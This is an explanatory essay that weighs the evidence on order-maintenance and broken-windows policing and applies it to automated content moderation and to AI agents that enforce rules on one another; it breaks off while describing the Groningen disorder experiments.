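# What the evidence on order-maintenance policing says about AI systems that police minor rule-breaking

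## Order-maintenance policing and the AI systems that enforce minor rules

Order-maintenance policing targets minor offences and disorderly conditions, such as public drinking, fare evasion, aggressive begging, graffiti, litter and abandoned buildings, in the hope that more orderly streets will also have fewer robberies and shootings. Police departments in the United States, Britain, Australia and elsewhere use some version of it. Criminologists have argued for four decades about whether it reduces serious crime and how it affects the people being policed.

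Software now does comparable work. Social media companies run programs that find and delete posts that break their rules, and researchers have built simulations in which AI agents (AI systems that act toward a goal with little step-by-step human direction) report one another for misconduct. Whoever runs such a system has to decide how severely to treat minor violations, meaning those that do little harm by themselves. Police chiefs have faced that decision for much longer, and researchers have studied their experience extensively.

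### From Newark to New York

The modern case for order maintenance comes from *Broken Windows* (Kelling and Wilson, 1982), an article in *The Atlantic*. It argued that one unrepaired window is a sign that no one cares, and so invites people to break the rest. According to this broken windows theory, disorder (visible minor rule-breaking or neglect) that is left unattended likewise leads to serious crime, by making people fearful and withdrawn.

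George Kelling helped evaluate a foot-patrol programme in Newark, New Jersey, and spent many hours walking with its officers. He and the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that residents there felt safer, although the crime rate had not fallen, because the officers kept order. One officer, whom they call Kelly, patrolled a run-down area around a train station and several bus stops. He let drunks and addicts sit on the stoops but not lie down. He allowed drinking on the side streets if the bottle was in a paper bag, but not at the main intersection. He did not let anyone beg from people waiting for a bus. Kelly had settled these rules with the "regulars" of the street, who ridiculed anyone who broke them. He arrested rule-breakers for vagrancy, especially those who bothered people at the bus stops. Kelling and Wilson admitted that some of what he did would probably not survive a legal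 challenge.

They thought officers should reinforce the control that a neighbourhood already exerts over itself, since the police could not replace it without enormous resources. They also saw that if the neighbourhood sets the standard, the police could become "the agents of neighborhood bigotry". They had no wholly satisfactory answer to this problem and relied on the careful selection, training and supervision of officers.

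*Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, Schnell and Welsh, 2024) points out that the article contained principles but very little instruction. The instruction came from New York, where William Bratton took over the Transit Police, then a separate force of some 4,000 officers, in April 1990. A quarter of a million passengers a day were dodging the fare, but the force saw robbery as its main job. Bratton told his officers that disorder, fare-beating and robbery were one problem. In *Declining Crime Rates*, Kelling and Bratton (1998), who acknowledged their stake in the story, described the subway as the "pretest" for the whole city.

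Bratton became commissioner of the New York City Police Department (NYPD) in January 1994, under Mayor Rudolph Giuliani. The targets of the NYPD's *Police Strategy No. 5* (1994) included aggressive panhandling, street prostitution, public drunkenness, reckless cycling and graffiti. The strategy gave precinct commanders authority over a range of disorderly conditions and promised more lawyers to help close illegal businesses. It also limited desk appearance tickets for low-level offences. These tickets let an arrested person go home with a court date, so limiting them kept more people in custody over minor offences.

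Bratton left in 1996, but his successors kept and expanded the enforcement side. According to Braga and colleagues, misdemeanour arrests rose from 2,482 per 100,000 residents in 1993 to 3,843 in 2013. Over the same period, violent crime fell from about 1,800 to 500 per 100,000. That coincidence made broken windows policing famous, but it proves little by itself because Bratton changed much else at the same time. He introduced Compstat, a system of regular meetings at which chiefs held precinct commanders to account for crime in their areas, and pushed harder against illegal guns. The economy also improved, and imprisonment rose.

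### Two ways of policing disorder

By the late 1990s, the idea of order-maintenance policing covered two rather different kinds of police work. Aggressive order maintenance relies on arrests, summonses and stops for minor offences. It is also commonly called zero-tolerance policing, as in *Zero-tolerance policing* (2021), a guide from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. In community problem-solving, police, residents and city agencies change the conditions that produce disorder at particular places. Officers may still make arrests, but only as one tool among several.

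Suppose men drink and quarrel at a corner shop every night. Under aggressive order maintenance, officers would come by each evening, write summonses for open containers and arrest anyone with an unpaid summons. Officers who favour problem-solving would meet the shopkeeper and neighbours, get the city to mend the street light and clear the vacant lot next door, agree on where people may sit, and arrest the one man who keeps starting fights. In one problem-solving project, the city of San Diego used its building codes to make property managers deal with disorder at troubled apartment complexes.

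The theory's founders sided with the problem-solving approach. Braga and colleagues note that Wilson and Kelling never used the term "zero tolerance" and denied that their idea required large numbers of arrests. According to the College of Policing, Bratton called the term "troublesome" and preferred to describe his work in New York as community policing. In a later *Politico* essay, *Don't Blame My 'Broken Windows' Theory For Poor Policing*, Kelling (2015) complained that others had committed "a lot of sins" in the theory's name. These objections are fair to the 1982 text, but by 2011 New York's officers were making more than 680,000 pedestrian stops a year. Any verdict on order maintenance has to cover the form that departments adopted as well as the one Wilson and Kelling intended.

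The argument continues in New York. The NYPD began a new drive against "quality-of-life" offences under Mayor Eric Adams, and his successor, Zohran Mamdani, kept the commissioner who started it. Feuerherd (2026) reported in *NYPD curbs spitting and idling tickets amid complaints about quality-of-life crackdown* that officers wrote more than 98,000 civil tickets in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, for infractions such as open containers and public urination. On November 6 the department told officers to stop ticketing people for spitting, except in the transit system, and for idling their engines, except after a specific complaint. A spokesperson called this a routine reminder. The department defends the tickets by saying that residents ask for them, through a growing number of calls to the city's complaint line.

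### Who enforces minor rules with AI

Social media companies write their own rules and enforce them with human reviewers and software. In *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) lists the usual sanctions as content removal and temporary or permanent account suspension. She notes that many users first learn of a rule when they break it, often unintentionally. By contrast, everybody on Kelly's beat knew the rules because the regulars had helped to make them.

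An automated moderator is software that detects rule-breaking content and hides it, deletes it or penalises its author without a human decision each time. Many use a classifier, a program that scores each post on how likely it is to break a rule. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes one that Facebook used on comments in 2022 to enforce its rule against violence and incitement. The system scores each comment from 0 to 1 and has two thresholds. If a comment passes the lower threshold, the system hides it from readers unless they change a setting to show all comments. If it passes the higher one, the system deletes it and sends the author a warning. An author with one other recent violation also loses the right to post for a day. Other users get no sign that a deleted comment existed, so any lesson from the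 punishment reaches mainly the author.

Incitement to violence is not a minor offence. But Facebook acknowledges in its own policy that people commonly threaten violence without meaning it, and the comments near an enforcement threshold are the doubtful cases. They are the platform's closest equivalent to a man drinking on the wrong street.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has since changed course twice. Blackwell records that it cut back automated detection sharply in January 2025. By June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026), it was moving most of its content and advertising review to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with the move due by the end of the year. Users can lose more than a comment to a false positive, when moderation treats a compliant act as a violation. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation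 is wrongly banning accounts*, described people who lost whole Facebook or Instagram accounts by mistake and whose appeals often went to another AI system. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reported that the pages of the No Kings protest coalition and of a candidate for the US Senate came down in the autumn of 2026, and that Meta blamed errors in its automation.

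Reddit leaves most rule-making to its communities, called subreddits, which are run by volunteer moderators. For years these moderators have used a bot named Automod, which acts when it finds particular words, phrases or patterns. A newer tool, the Rules Hub, uses language models to judge whether a post or comment violates the "intent" of a rule (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). Moderators choose whether the tool flags a suspect post for them or removes it automatically. Reddit tried it in more than 700 communities and opened it to all newly created ones in August 2026, with a wider release planned, according to Loupia (2026), in *Reddit lance un hub IA pour aider les modérateurs*. The usual sanction is mild, since the author loses one post in one community. Reddit is also closer to the Newark model than Facebook is, because its communities set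 their own rules and decide how strictly to apply them, while Facebook has a single set of standards.

In the newest arrangement, AI agents both enforce the rules and are subject to them. People already send personal agents onto MoltBook, a platform where agents interact with one another, and companies use agents to market products. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated such settings. In one of them, agents compete to write the most popular advertisement under rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies, and any agent may report another for a violation. A sanctioned agent is removed and earns nothing for the rest of the run. In the simplest version, a single report is enough to remove an agent, and no one checks whether it is true.

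### What there is to find out

In disputes about minor rules, people conflate three separate questions: whether minor violations lead to serious harm, whether punishing them prevents that harm, and what the downsides of punishing them are.

If public drinking drives residents indoors and leaves the street to robbers, arresting the drinkers could still fail to reduce robbery, perhaps because it turns the neighbours against the police, while mending a street light succeeds. Enforcement might also cut crime even if disorder caused none of it. Kelling and Bratton found that many chronic, serious offenders in the subway also dodged fares, so stopping fare dodgers gave officers a chance to arrest people wanted for something worse. If enforcement cut crime by finding offenders in this way, its success would not be evidence for broken windows theory. Similarly, when a platform deletes an insult,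 it may keep a thread from turning into threats, or it may only remove an insult that would have led to nothing worse.

The harms of enforcing minor rules include fines, lost time, criminal records, wrongful bans and damage to legitimacy, which is people's belief that an authority is entitled to make rules and be obeyed. If an authority loses legitimacy, people may stop reporting crimes or following the rules it cares about most. So a policy could reduce serious harm and still not be worthwhile overall.

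To measure any of this, researchers need to know what would have happened without the enforcement. A randomised trial estimates that by assigning the enforcement at random. For example, researchers could take forty street corners where people drink, draw twenty by lottery for nightly patrols, leave the other twenty to ordinary policing, and count the robberies on each a year later. Because the corners were chosen at random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the patrols.

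Researchers often cannot assign enforcement by lottery, so they look for a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes enforcement in one place but not in another. For example, a court order might halt fare-evasion tickets in one borough but not in the next. If robbery then rises only where the tickets stopped, that is evidence that the tickets were holding it down, although something else may have changed in that borough in the same month.

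Platforms have a particular reason to avoid random trials, which would mean leaving harmful posts up on purpose. Researchers can use the platforms' deletion thresholds instead. If a classifier deletes comments that score above 0.90, comments at 0.899 and 0.901 are nearly identical but only the second is deleted, so researchers can compare how the two commenters behave afterwards. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues use a "fuzzy" version of this design, because some comments below the threshold are deleted after users report them and some above it stay up. Suppose the chance of deletion jumps from 20% to 70% at the threshold, and commenters just above it go on to commit 0.1 fewer violations each. Crossing the threshold causes deletion for only half of the comments near it, so the effect of a deletion is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2 fewer violations. The method gives no information about comments far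 from the threshold, including the plainly vicious ones.

A meta-analysis combines many studies into one average. For disorder policing, Braga and colleagues start from four counts per study. Say recorded crimes fall from 200 to 150 where police tried the new approach, and from 200 to 180 in a comparison area. They multiply the first area's "before" by the second area's "after" and divide by the product of the other two counts:

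(200 × 180) ÷ (150 × 200) = 1.2

A result of 1 means that crime changed in the same proportion in both areas, and anything above 1 means that it fell further where the police did something new. The average uses the logarithms of these ratios and gives more weight to more precise studies, usually those with more recorded crimes. If problem-solving worked and mass arrests did not, a single average would not accurately describe either, so Braga and colleagues also calculate a separate average for each.

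## Three views on enforcing minor rules

Most people who argue about order maintenance hold one of three views. Some want the authorities to enforce minor rules consistently, some think such enforcement does more harm than good, and some prefer problem-solving, which means changing the conditions that produce disorder rather than punishing the people involved. The groups overlap. Kelling defended the first view for decades and later claimed the third as his own, and several opponents of mass arrests support problem-solving.

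### Enforce minor rules consistently

Kelling and Wilson described a chain of events that begins with neglect. They drew on the psychologist Philip Zimbardo, who in 1969 left one car without licence plates in the Bronx and another in Palo Alto, California. People began stripping the Bronx car within ten minutes. Nobody touched the Palo Alto car for more than a week. Then Zimbardo hit it with a sledgehammer, and passers-by wrecked it within a few hours. Kelling and Wilson concluded that even people who think of themselves as law-abiding will join in once property looks as if no one cares about it. This is weak evidence, because Zimbardo used only two cars and began the damage to the second one himself.

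"Broken Windows" (Wilson and Kelling, 1982) argues that unchecked misbehaviour leads to more of it, just as one unrepaired window leads to more broken ones. In its example, an owner abandons a house and someone smashes a window. Adults stop scolding rowdy children. Teenagers gather outside the corner shop and refuse to leave when the shopkeeper asks, people start drinking there, and beggars approach pedestrians. None of this is serious crime, but residents take it as a sign that violence is rising, so they go out less and keep to themselves when they do. Their fear need not match the danger. When an interviewer asked people in one housing project to name its most dangerous spot, they chose a place where young people drank and played music, although no crime had occurred there.

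Residents who stay indoors no longer challenge anyone. Kelling and Wilson used the term informal control for what is lost, which includes scolding, requests from shopkeepers and readiness to phone the police. They thought that robbers notice its absence. A thief may reason that if a neighbourhood cannot keep a beggar from annoying people, its residents are even less likely to call the police about a mugging. Once robbers move in, residents withdraw further, and some give up on the police altogether. Kelling and Wilson thought this made serious crime more likely than in places where people still felt able to control the street, though not inevitable.

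Wilson and Kelling would enforce a rule even against someone who has hurt nobody. They conceded that arresting a single harmless drunk seems unjust, "and in a sense it is", but they thought that ignoring a hundred vagrants could destroy a community. By the same reasoning, they thought foot patrols were useless in the most crime-ridden areas, unnecessary in stable ones, and most useful in neighbourhoods at a tipping point, where order was slipping but people still used the streets.

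Deterrence is a separate argument because it concerns the person the police catch and doesn't depend on onlookers being frightened. Bratton (2015), in *Broken Windows and Quality-of-Life Policing in New York City*, a report from his second term as commissioner, wrote that a misdemeanour arrest often prevents someone "from graduating to committing felonies". On this view, a young man caught jumping a turnstile learns early that the police will act, and stops before he does something that would send him to prison. Kelling and Bratton (2015), in *Why We Need Broken Windows Policing*, argued that this spares offenders as well as victims, and noted that New York was sending far fewer people to state prison. But any large fall in crime would have had that result, whatever caused it.

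Supporters of consistent enforcement do not necessarily want an arrest every time, and may accept a mild response as long as there is one. In Bratton's first six months at the Transit Police, officers made 80 percent more arrests, but they also made more than four times as many ejections, in which an officer puts the rule-breaker out of the station. Bratton wanted "a warning before a summons, a summons before an arrest", with less leniency for people caught repeatedly.

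*Broken Windows Britain* (Bowles, 2026), written for the Prosperity Institute, a think tank, argues for enforcing minor rules in Britain. Bowles wants standard, graduated penalties, regular patrols by neighbourhood teams, prompt repair of public places and more use of stop and search. He admits that his own figures fit poorly with the chain from disorder to serious crime. Homicides fell to 499 in the year to September 2025, the lowest in nearly 50 years, while recorded shoplifting rose by 20 percent in 2024. British neglect of broken windows, he writes, has so far led mainly to "many more broken windows". He thinks serious crime may yet follow, but if the delay can be of any length, no evidence could refute the chain. It is also unclear whether disorder in general has risen, since by his account the share of adults who have seen or suffered antisocial behaviour has stayed about the same for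 a decade. Bowles therefore relies heavily on the claim that disorder damages people's lives whether or not robbery follows.

Thacher, a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, defended that claim more fully in *Order Maintenance Reconsidered* (2004). He thought that supporters of order maintenance had made the same mistake as American supporters of school desegregation, who relied on the prediction that black children would learn more in integrated schools. By the time researchers found only small effects, the moral case for integration had dropped out of the debate. He also doubted that an effect on crime, even a real one, could justify punishing a beggar, because the robber chooses to rob. Courts likewise do not convict film-makers when a film gives a criminal an idea.

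Thacher's own justification uses two ideas from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. An accumulative harm is an act that does almost no damage alone but ruins something if many people do it, such as littering. An offence, in Feinberg's sense, is an act that frightens, disgusts or humiliates people who have not agreed to it, such as shouting abuse at pedestrians. In a later handbook chapter, *Order Maintenance Policing*, Thacher defined disorder as the unfair use of shared space. For example, people who litter enjoy a clean park only because others do not litter.

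This defence covers only carefully drafted rules. The New York subway had a rule against "obstructing", which could have caught a passenger who stopped at the foot of the stairs to get her bearings. A working group studied photographs and video of the stations, realised that the actual problem was people lying down, and rewrote the rule to prohibit that.

An automated moderator suits this view in one respect, because it can check every post, while no police force can watch every street. It would respond to each minor violation quickly and mildly, and more severely when the same person repeated it. The 33 moderation professionals in Blackwell's workshops also considered consistency a mark of successful moderation. If users see one insult stay up and a similar one removed, they may conclude that enforcement is a matter of luck and risk breaking the rules themselves. But the professionals also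 wanted decisions to fit the context, which is hard to combine with consistency. Thacher quotes Kelling's example of a man begging at the top of the subway stairs, who is no threat in the morning rush but frightens an elderly woman alone at 10 p.m. Software can apply a rule against lying down the same way every time, but a rule against frightening people is much harder to apply consistently.

The chain and the deterrence argument also call for different designs. Deterrence works only if the person who wrote an insult learns of the penalty. The chain depends on what onlookers see, so the operator should remove the insult before many people see it and perhaps, unlike Facebook, leave a notice that a moderator removed it.

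The chain would be doubtful if, among neighbourhoods equal in poverty and in trust between neighbours, the more disorderly ones had no more serious crime later on, or if cleaning up a street did not bring residents back onto it. The deterrence argument would fail if people arrested for minor offences went on to commit as many felonies as similar people whom the police had let go. None of these results would affect Thacher's argument. His argument would be weaker if enforcement left parks and stations no more pleasant to use, or if officers could not be kept from using the rules as a pretext for searching people they already suspected. His handbook chapter describes the temptation to do this as being as old as the modern police.

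### Enforcement does more harm than good

In *Policing Disorder* (2002), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt asked why the word "disorder" covers graffiti and fare-dodging but not police brutality, tax evasion and accounting fraud. He argued that people come to see certain acts as disorderly mostly because the authorities punish them. The "squeegee man", who washed the windscreens of waiting cars and asked for money, came to be seen as a measure of crime in New York because of the campaign against him. People sitting on the front steps may suggest in one neighbourhood that nobody is in charge, and in another that the neighbours know each other well. If Harcourt is right, the signal that Kelling and Wilson described depends on who is reading it, and whoever writes the list of offences decides whose habits become illegal.

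The history of public-order law gives some reason to take his question seriously. Thacher's chapter records that New York's police once charged gay men with disorderly conduct so often that they gave those arrests their own subcategory, "degeneracy". Kelling himself recalled the Black Codes, the vague vagrancy laws that Southern states passed after the Civil War. When black people could not pay fines for these minor offences, courts sent them to forced labour on farms.

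Harcourt did not deny that a crackdown on minor offences might reduce crime. Like the subway's fare checks, it gives officers a legal reason to search and fingerprint people, and he thought this surveillance would explain any reduction. Police arrested John Royster for jumping a turnstile, and a computer matched his fingerprints to those at the scene of a murder on Park Avenue. Bratton compared the subway arrests to opening boxes of Cracker Jack, a snack sold with a toy inside, because an officer never knew whether he would find a gun or a wanted man. On this explanation, tidier streets are a by-product, and the burden falls on everyone officers stop. In 2000, black people were about a quarter of New York's population and half of the adults arrested there for misdemeanours. Judging by Harcourt's figures, drug charges, which have little to do with repairing visible disorder, made up nearly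 four-fifths of the growth in misdemeanour arrests after 1993.

Supporters answer the question of who decides what counts as disorder by pointing to public opinion. Kelling and Bratton cite the political scientist Wesley Skogan's survey of 13,000 residents in 40 neighbourhoods, in which people of different races and classes broadly agreed on what was disorderly. They also cite a poll from August 2014, taken after Eric Garner died during an arrest for selling untaxed cigarettes, in which black New Yorkers supported broken windows enforcement by 56 to 37 percent. Thacher adds that Harcourt discusses disorder too abstractly, since nobody would call it artistic ferment when a man urinates in full view of a crowd. These replies weaken the idea that disorder is something the police invent. They are less convincing as a defence of arrests, because people can agree that public drinking is a nuisance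 and still disagree about whether an officer should handcuff the drinker. In the 2014 poll, 90 percent of black respondents said that the police had "no excuse" for how they had treated Garner.

The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people's belief in the legitimacy of the authorities predicted whether they kept the law better than their fear of getting caught did. For his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, he interviewed 1,575 residents of Chicago and spoke to about 800 of them again a year later. His finding weakens the argument that more enforcement should bring more obedience, which assumes that people obey mainly because they fear punishment. Legitimacy depended on procedural justice, or fairness in how decisions are made. People wanted an officer or judge to hear them out, apply the rules neutrally, treat them with respect and explain the decision. Those who thought the process was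 fair often accepted a result that went against them.

Minor rules matter a great deal in Tyler's theory because many people deal with the police only over such rules. Suppose an officer gives a man a summons for drinking a beer on his own steps and will not listen to him. The man thinks a little less of the police, and a month later he may not tell them who shot his neighbour. The theory counts against mass enforcement to the extent that officers pressed to make many stops have no time to treat people fairly. It does not count against enforcing minor rules as such, because an officer who politely explains a warning could raise people's opinion of the police.

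In her 2018 book *Misdemeanorland*, the sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann studied how courts handled such cases. After 1994, the police sent New York's lower courts far more misdemeanour cases than the courts could try. In her account, judges and prosecutors largely stopped asking whether defendants had committed the offence and began to sort them by their record of earlier encounters. They marked people by creating records that officials would look up at the next arrest. They also imposed what she calls procedural hassle, such as hours in custody and repeated court dates, and made defendants prove themselves, for example by completing a programme or staying out of trouble for a fixed time.

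A man arrested for fare-dodging may accept an offer under which the court will dismiss the charge if he is not arrested again within six months. Even if he is never convicted, he has spent a night in a cell and lost a day's pay. If police arrest him again in the fifth month, the prosecutor will make a worse offer because his first case is still open. Bratton defended his policy by saying that people arrested for misdemeanours "don't go to prison, and they rarely go to jail". That may be accurate, but it leaves out the penalties that come from the process itself. Bratton also thought it sensible to refuse warnings to people with several arrests and open cases. But people in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods acquire such records faster than people who behave the same way elsewhere, so a record partly reflects where someone lives.

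Anyone who accepts these criticisms would let an automated moderator punish only clear and serious violations. It might hide doubtful comments without penalising the author's account, and a person would explain the decision and hear the appeal. Critics would be especially wary of penalties that build up. On Facebook, two false positives close together can bring a one-day posting ban for someone who has broken no rule, because the first error counts against the user much as an old arrest does in the misdemeanour courts. Critics would also ask whether users helped write the rules, as they do in Reddit's communities. One of Harcourt's points does not apply to platforms, because the police needed the turnstile arrest as a reason to search, whereas a company can already read every public post. If New York's crackdown worked mainly through searches, copying it would probably achieve less on a platform.

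The case for harm would be weaker if people in heavily policed neighbourhoods reported crimes and helped investigators as readily as people in similar places with lighter enforcement, or if people whose minor cases were dismissed did as well afterwards as similar people who were never arrested. A large enough fall in violence could also outweigh the costs for the neighbourhoods that bear them. Tyler's theory would be weaker if training officers in fair treatment did not increase trust. Thacher (2019), in *The Aspiration of Scientific Policing*, reports that a committee of the US National Academies found surprisingly little direct evidence that such training increases trust, though this reflects a gap in the research more than a finding that the training fails.

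### Change the conditions

When police arrest the men drinking outside a shop on Friday, other men may be drinking there by Sunday. The legal scholar Herman Goldstein thought that police too often treat each such incident as new, responding to "the most overt, one-time symptom" of a problem, and so have to keep coming back. His alternative, problem-oriented policing, starts with why incidents recur in a particular place.

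The criminologist Anthony Braga and his colleagues accept much of what Wilson and Kelling said about disorder and crime, but want police to work with residents to create order and to resist the drift towards zero tolerance. Thacher describes an example from Jersey City, New Jersey, where police wanted to end street prostitution in a five-block area. They arrested sex workers and their customers, but they also worked with a treatment centre and a citizens' group to find help for the women, and persuaded the public works department to clean and fence a vacant lot littered with mattresses. The fence could stay in place without officers present, and it gave nobody a criminal record.

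Kelling said in 2015 that this was what broken windows had always meant. He wrote that police should look for the least intrusive way to solve a problem and use arrest only as a last resort. He named building inspectors, teachers, clergy and medical staff among the people who could help. His reasons went back to the early 1970s, when he began listening to residents of poor, mostly minority neighbourhoods list their five greatest concerns. At least three were usually problems such as graffiti, abandoned homes or youths drinking in parks. He concluded that residents wanted someone to deal with these problems, which an arrest may or may not do.

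Several police departments have put this into practice. Thacher quotes a training bulletin from New Haven, Connecticut, that told officers first to explain the rules, for example at neighbourhood meetings, then to warn people who persisted, and only then to write tickets or make arrests. In Dayton, Ohio, where residents kept complaining about student parties, the police brought the two sides together to write guidelines, which they reviewed every year. Students could spill into the street as long as cars and ambulances could get through. As early as 1908, the police chief of Cleveland told his officers to warn minor offenders where possible and to take children home to their parents. Thacher notes that arrests for drunkenness and disorderly conduct immediately fell by two-thirds.

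Kelling's critics did not believe his account of his own theory. HuffPost's *Broken-Windows Policing Is a High-Arrest Program*, a contributor's reply to his essay, pointed out that Kelling himself measured broken windows policing by counting misdemeanour arrests. Harcourt had already made the same complaint about a study that Kelling led for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. The 1982 article is also harsher than Kelling's later summary. In it, he and Wilson called it a mistake to take away the power to arrest people for disreputable behaviour that harms no one. They also described Chicago officers who chased gang members out of a housing project by force, with the residents' approval, and admitted that this was hard to reconcile with due process. Kelling's 2015 essay is good evidence of what he recommended by then, but departments could also draw on the harsher passages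 from 1982. Jumaane Williams, a New York councilman who pressed for stricter police oversight, made a milder complaint in The Marshall Project's *A Millennial's Guide to Broken Windows* (2015), saying that his problem with the theory was "more about the application of it".

Problem-solving is also hard to tell apart from the policy it is meant to replace. Kelling and Bratton cite two of Braga's randomised experiments, in Jersey City and in Lowell, Massachusetts, as support for their position, because the problem-solving there involved aggressive order maintenance. If police make arrests and fence off a lot in the same month and crime falls, supporters of either approach can claim the credit. Thacher makes a related complaint about researchers' labels. Programmes classed as community policing range from a four-page newsletter to a gang project with its own truancy court, so a police chief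 who hears that such programmes work learns little about what to do.

Changing the conditions also does not settle who decides what counts as a problem. Residents who meet with the police may agree that the problem is a homeless man sleeping on a bench. If the city then replaces the bench with one nobody can lie on, the change can exclude him as effectively as an arrest, but without a charge he could contest in court.

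An operator who took this approach online would use detection software to find out where violations cluster and why. Suppose a platform recommends a discussion group to people because they argue with its members, and those people post most of the insults there. The operator could change the recommendations, slow down replies in a heated thread, show the relevant rule above the box where people type, or ask them to reread a comment before posting it. None of these steps requires the operator to decide that somebody broke a rule, so a user affected by a mistake loses a few seconds instead of an account. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulated advertising market, an operator could reward something other than popularity and so have less need to remove agents.

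This approach would look much weaker if repairs, lighting and social services achieved nothing without extra enforcement, or if the drinkers and robbers moved a street away. It would also lose much of its appeal if arrests alone worked just as well for less money. On a platform, it would look much weaker if prompts and slower replies reduced rudeness but not the number of threats.

### The facts in dispute

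The three camps disagree partly about values. Thacher thinks a fair share of public space is worth protecting for its own sake, and crime figures can't disprove that. But the camps also make different predictions, which researchers can test.

Kelling and Wilson disagree with Harcourt about whether disorder leads to serious crime or whether poverty and weak ties between neighbours produce both. Kelling and Wilson's argument requires disorder to have an effect of its own, and Harcourt thinks the best evidence is against that. The case for problem-solving can hold under either explanation if the same conditions enable both disorder and serious crime, as when a dark corner attracts drinkers and also shelters robbers.

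Bratton expects a person punished for breaking a minor rule to commit fewer felonies, while Kohler-Hausmann's account suggests that he will carry a record that brings harsher consequences at his next arrest. Each may be right about some people, so it matters how many people fit each account and whether officers or software can tell them apart beforehand.

How other people react is also in dispute. If Kelling and Wilson are right, residents who see the police keep order will use the street again and help to control it. Tyler's theory implies that residents' response depends on how the police behave, so two equally strict departments could get opposite results. The Jersey City project also raises the question of how much of any improvement comes from the arrests, how much from the presence of officers and how much from the fence.

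For an automated moderator, all of this also depends on how often the software is wrong. If it deletes many harmless comments, users cannot learn the rule from its decisions, and even supporters of strict enforcement have reason to object.

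## Whether visible minor rule-breaking leads to serious harm

Researchers have tried to test Kelling and Wilson's claim that disorder leads step by step to robbery without also testing the effects of punishing it. Some compare orderly and disorderly neighbourhoods. Others add litter to a place or clear it away, then watch what people do.

### Comparing neighbourhoods

In *Disorder and Decline* (1990), Skogan used his survey of 40 neighbourhoods to show that residents of more disorderly neighbourhoods reported more crime, even after he allowed for poverty, racial make-up and how often people moved. In his analysis, social and economic conditions affected robbery through their effect on disorder.

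In 1998 Harcourt reanalysed Skogan's data. When he left out several neighbourhoods where disorder and crime were very strongly linked, he found no link among the rest. Braga and colleagues note that other scholars replied that he had shown only that the data were sensitive to extreme cases. If he had instead left out the neighbourhoods with the weakest link, the connection would have looked stronger. The objection is fair, but it does not make Skogan's result reliable, because something peculiar to the few neighbourhoods the pattern depends on may explain it. The pattern may also be real, since Kelling and Wilson expected disorder to matter most in neighbourhoods at a tipping point, but 40 neighbourhoods are too few to tell.

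The criminologist Ralph Taylor made the more basic objection that Kelling and Wilson had described a sequence of events, but Skogan had not followed neighbourhoods through it. Taylor used several years of data from Baltimore. In 2001 he reported modest support for the idea that disorder leads to later serious crime, but he found that a neighbourhood's initial standing predicted later crime better than its disorder did.

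For a study published in 1999, the sociologists Robert Sampson and Stephen Raudenbush measured disorder without relying on residents' impressions. Their team filmed more than 23,000 street segments in Chicago and rated the footage for signs of disorder, producing scores for 196 neighbourhoods. They combined these scores with police records, the census and a survey of more than 3,500 residents. The survey measured collective efficacy, which is trust among neighbours and a shared expectation that they will step in when something goes wrong. A typical question in this research is whether neighbours would do something about children fighting.

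Once Sampson and Raudenbush controlled for collective efficacy and the make-up of each neighbourhood, disorder was no longer significantly related to serious crime, except for robbery. They concluded that disorder and crime mostly have the same causes. On this view, graffiti and assault both appear where neighbours are poor and do not trust one another, and cleaning off the graffiti would not prevent the assault. The robbery result is a problem for their conclusion, because Kelling and Wilson used robbery to explain how disorder leads to serious crime.

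Their critics think they adjusted for the wrong thing. Suppose litter makes neighbours trust one another less, and burglars take advantage of the mistrust. A researcher who compares only neighbourhoods with equal trust will miss the link between litter and burglary, because she has held constant the trust through which litter has its effect. If mistrust came first and caused both the litter and the burglaries, the same comparison correctly finds that litter doesn't lead to burglary. The calculation is the same either way, so researchers need to know which came first to tell the two cases apart.

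Xu, Fiedler and Flaming raised this objection in 2005, and Sampson and Raudenbush's own results give it some support. Sampson and Raudenbush found that disorder attracted robbery, which lowered collective efficacy and so led to more robbery, but they found no such loop for homicide. *Disorder in the Neighborhood* (Lanfear, 2017) includes a diagram of the theory with arrows running both ways between disorder, fear, informal control and crime. Lanfear pointed out that nobody can estimate all of these effects at once from observations alone. Another criticism is that Sampson and Raudenbush's Chicago team recorded social disorder in the morning, when fewer people are likely to be drinking on the corner.

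O'Brien, Farrell and Welsh (2019), in *Looking Through Broken Windows*, pooled the research on whether disorder makes residents more aggressive and more afraid of crime. They concluded that the apparent effects came from the way researchers had designed their studies. Their companion meta-analysis, *Broken (windows) theory* (2019), identified 198 studies of disorder and health. People who perceived more disorder around them had worse mental health and more substance abuse, but there was no consistent evidence that disorder harmed physical health or led to risky behaviour. Even the mental-health result came from studies that asked the same people about both their street and how they felt. Depressed people may notice more litter than their neighbours do, which could produce this correlation even if litter had no effect on mental health. Many studies also failed to account for income or collective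 efficacy.

O'Brien summed up the two analyses for Northeastern University (2019), where he works, by saying that the evidence "does not stand, in terms of how disorder impacts individuals". He limits the claim to individuals, and the analyses are about residents, so they count against the idea that living amid disorder makes people aggressive. They bear much less on whether a robber from another part of town chooses a street because it looks neglected. Researchers also have not settled whether disorder is linked to fear. Brandon Welsh, who worked on both analyses, also co-wrote Braga and colleagues' 2024 review, which describes that link as well supported.

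### Adding disorder to a street

Experiments can rule out mistrust among neighbours as the cause of disorder, because the experimenters create the disorder themselves. *The Spreading of Disorder* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2008) reports six such experiments in Groningen, in the Netherlands. In one, the experimenters attached flyers to the handlebars of bicycles parked in an alley with no bins. The owners had to remove the flyer to ride comfortably, and could either take it with them or drop it. The alley walls were clean on some days and covered in graffiti on others, next to a sign prohibiting graffiti. In another experiment, a temporary fence closed the main entrance to a car park but left a gap of about 50 centimetres. Signs told people to take a 200-metre detour and not to lock bicycles to the fence. The experimenters either locked four bicycles to the fence or stood them a metre away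 from it.

In the theft experiments, the researchers left an envelope hanging out of a letterbox, with a €5 note visible through the envelope's window. They counted taking or opening the envelope as theft.

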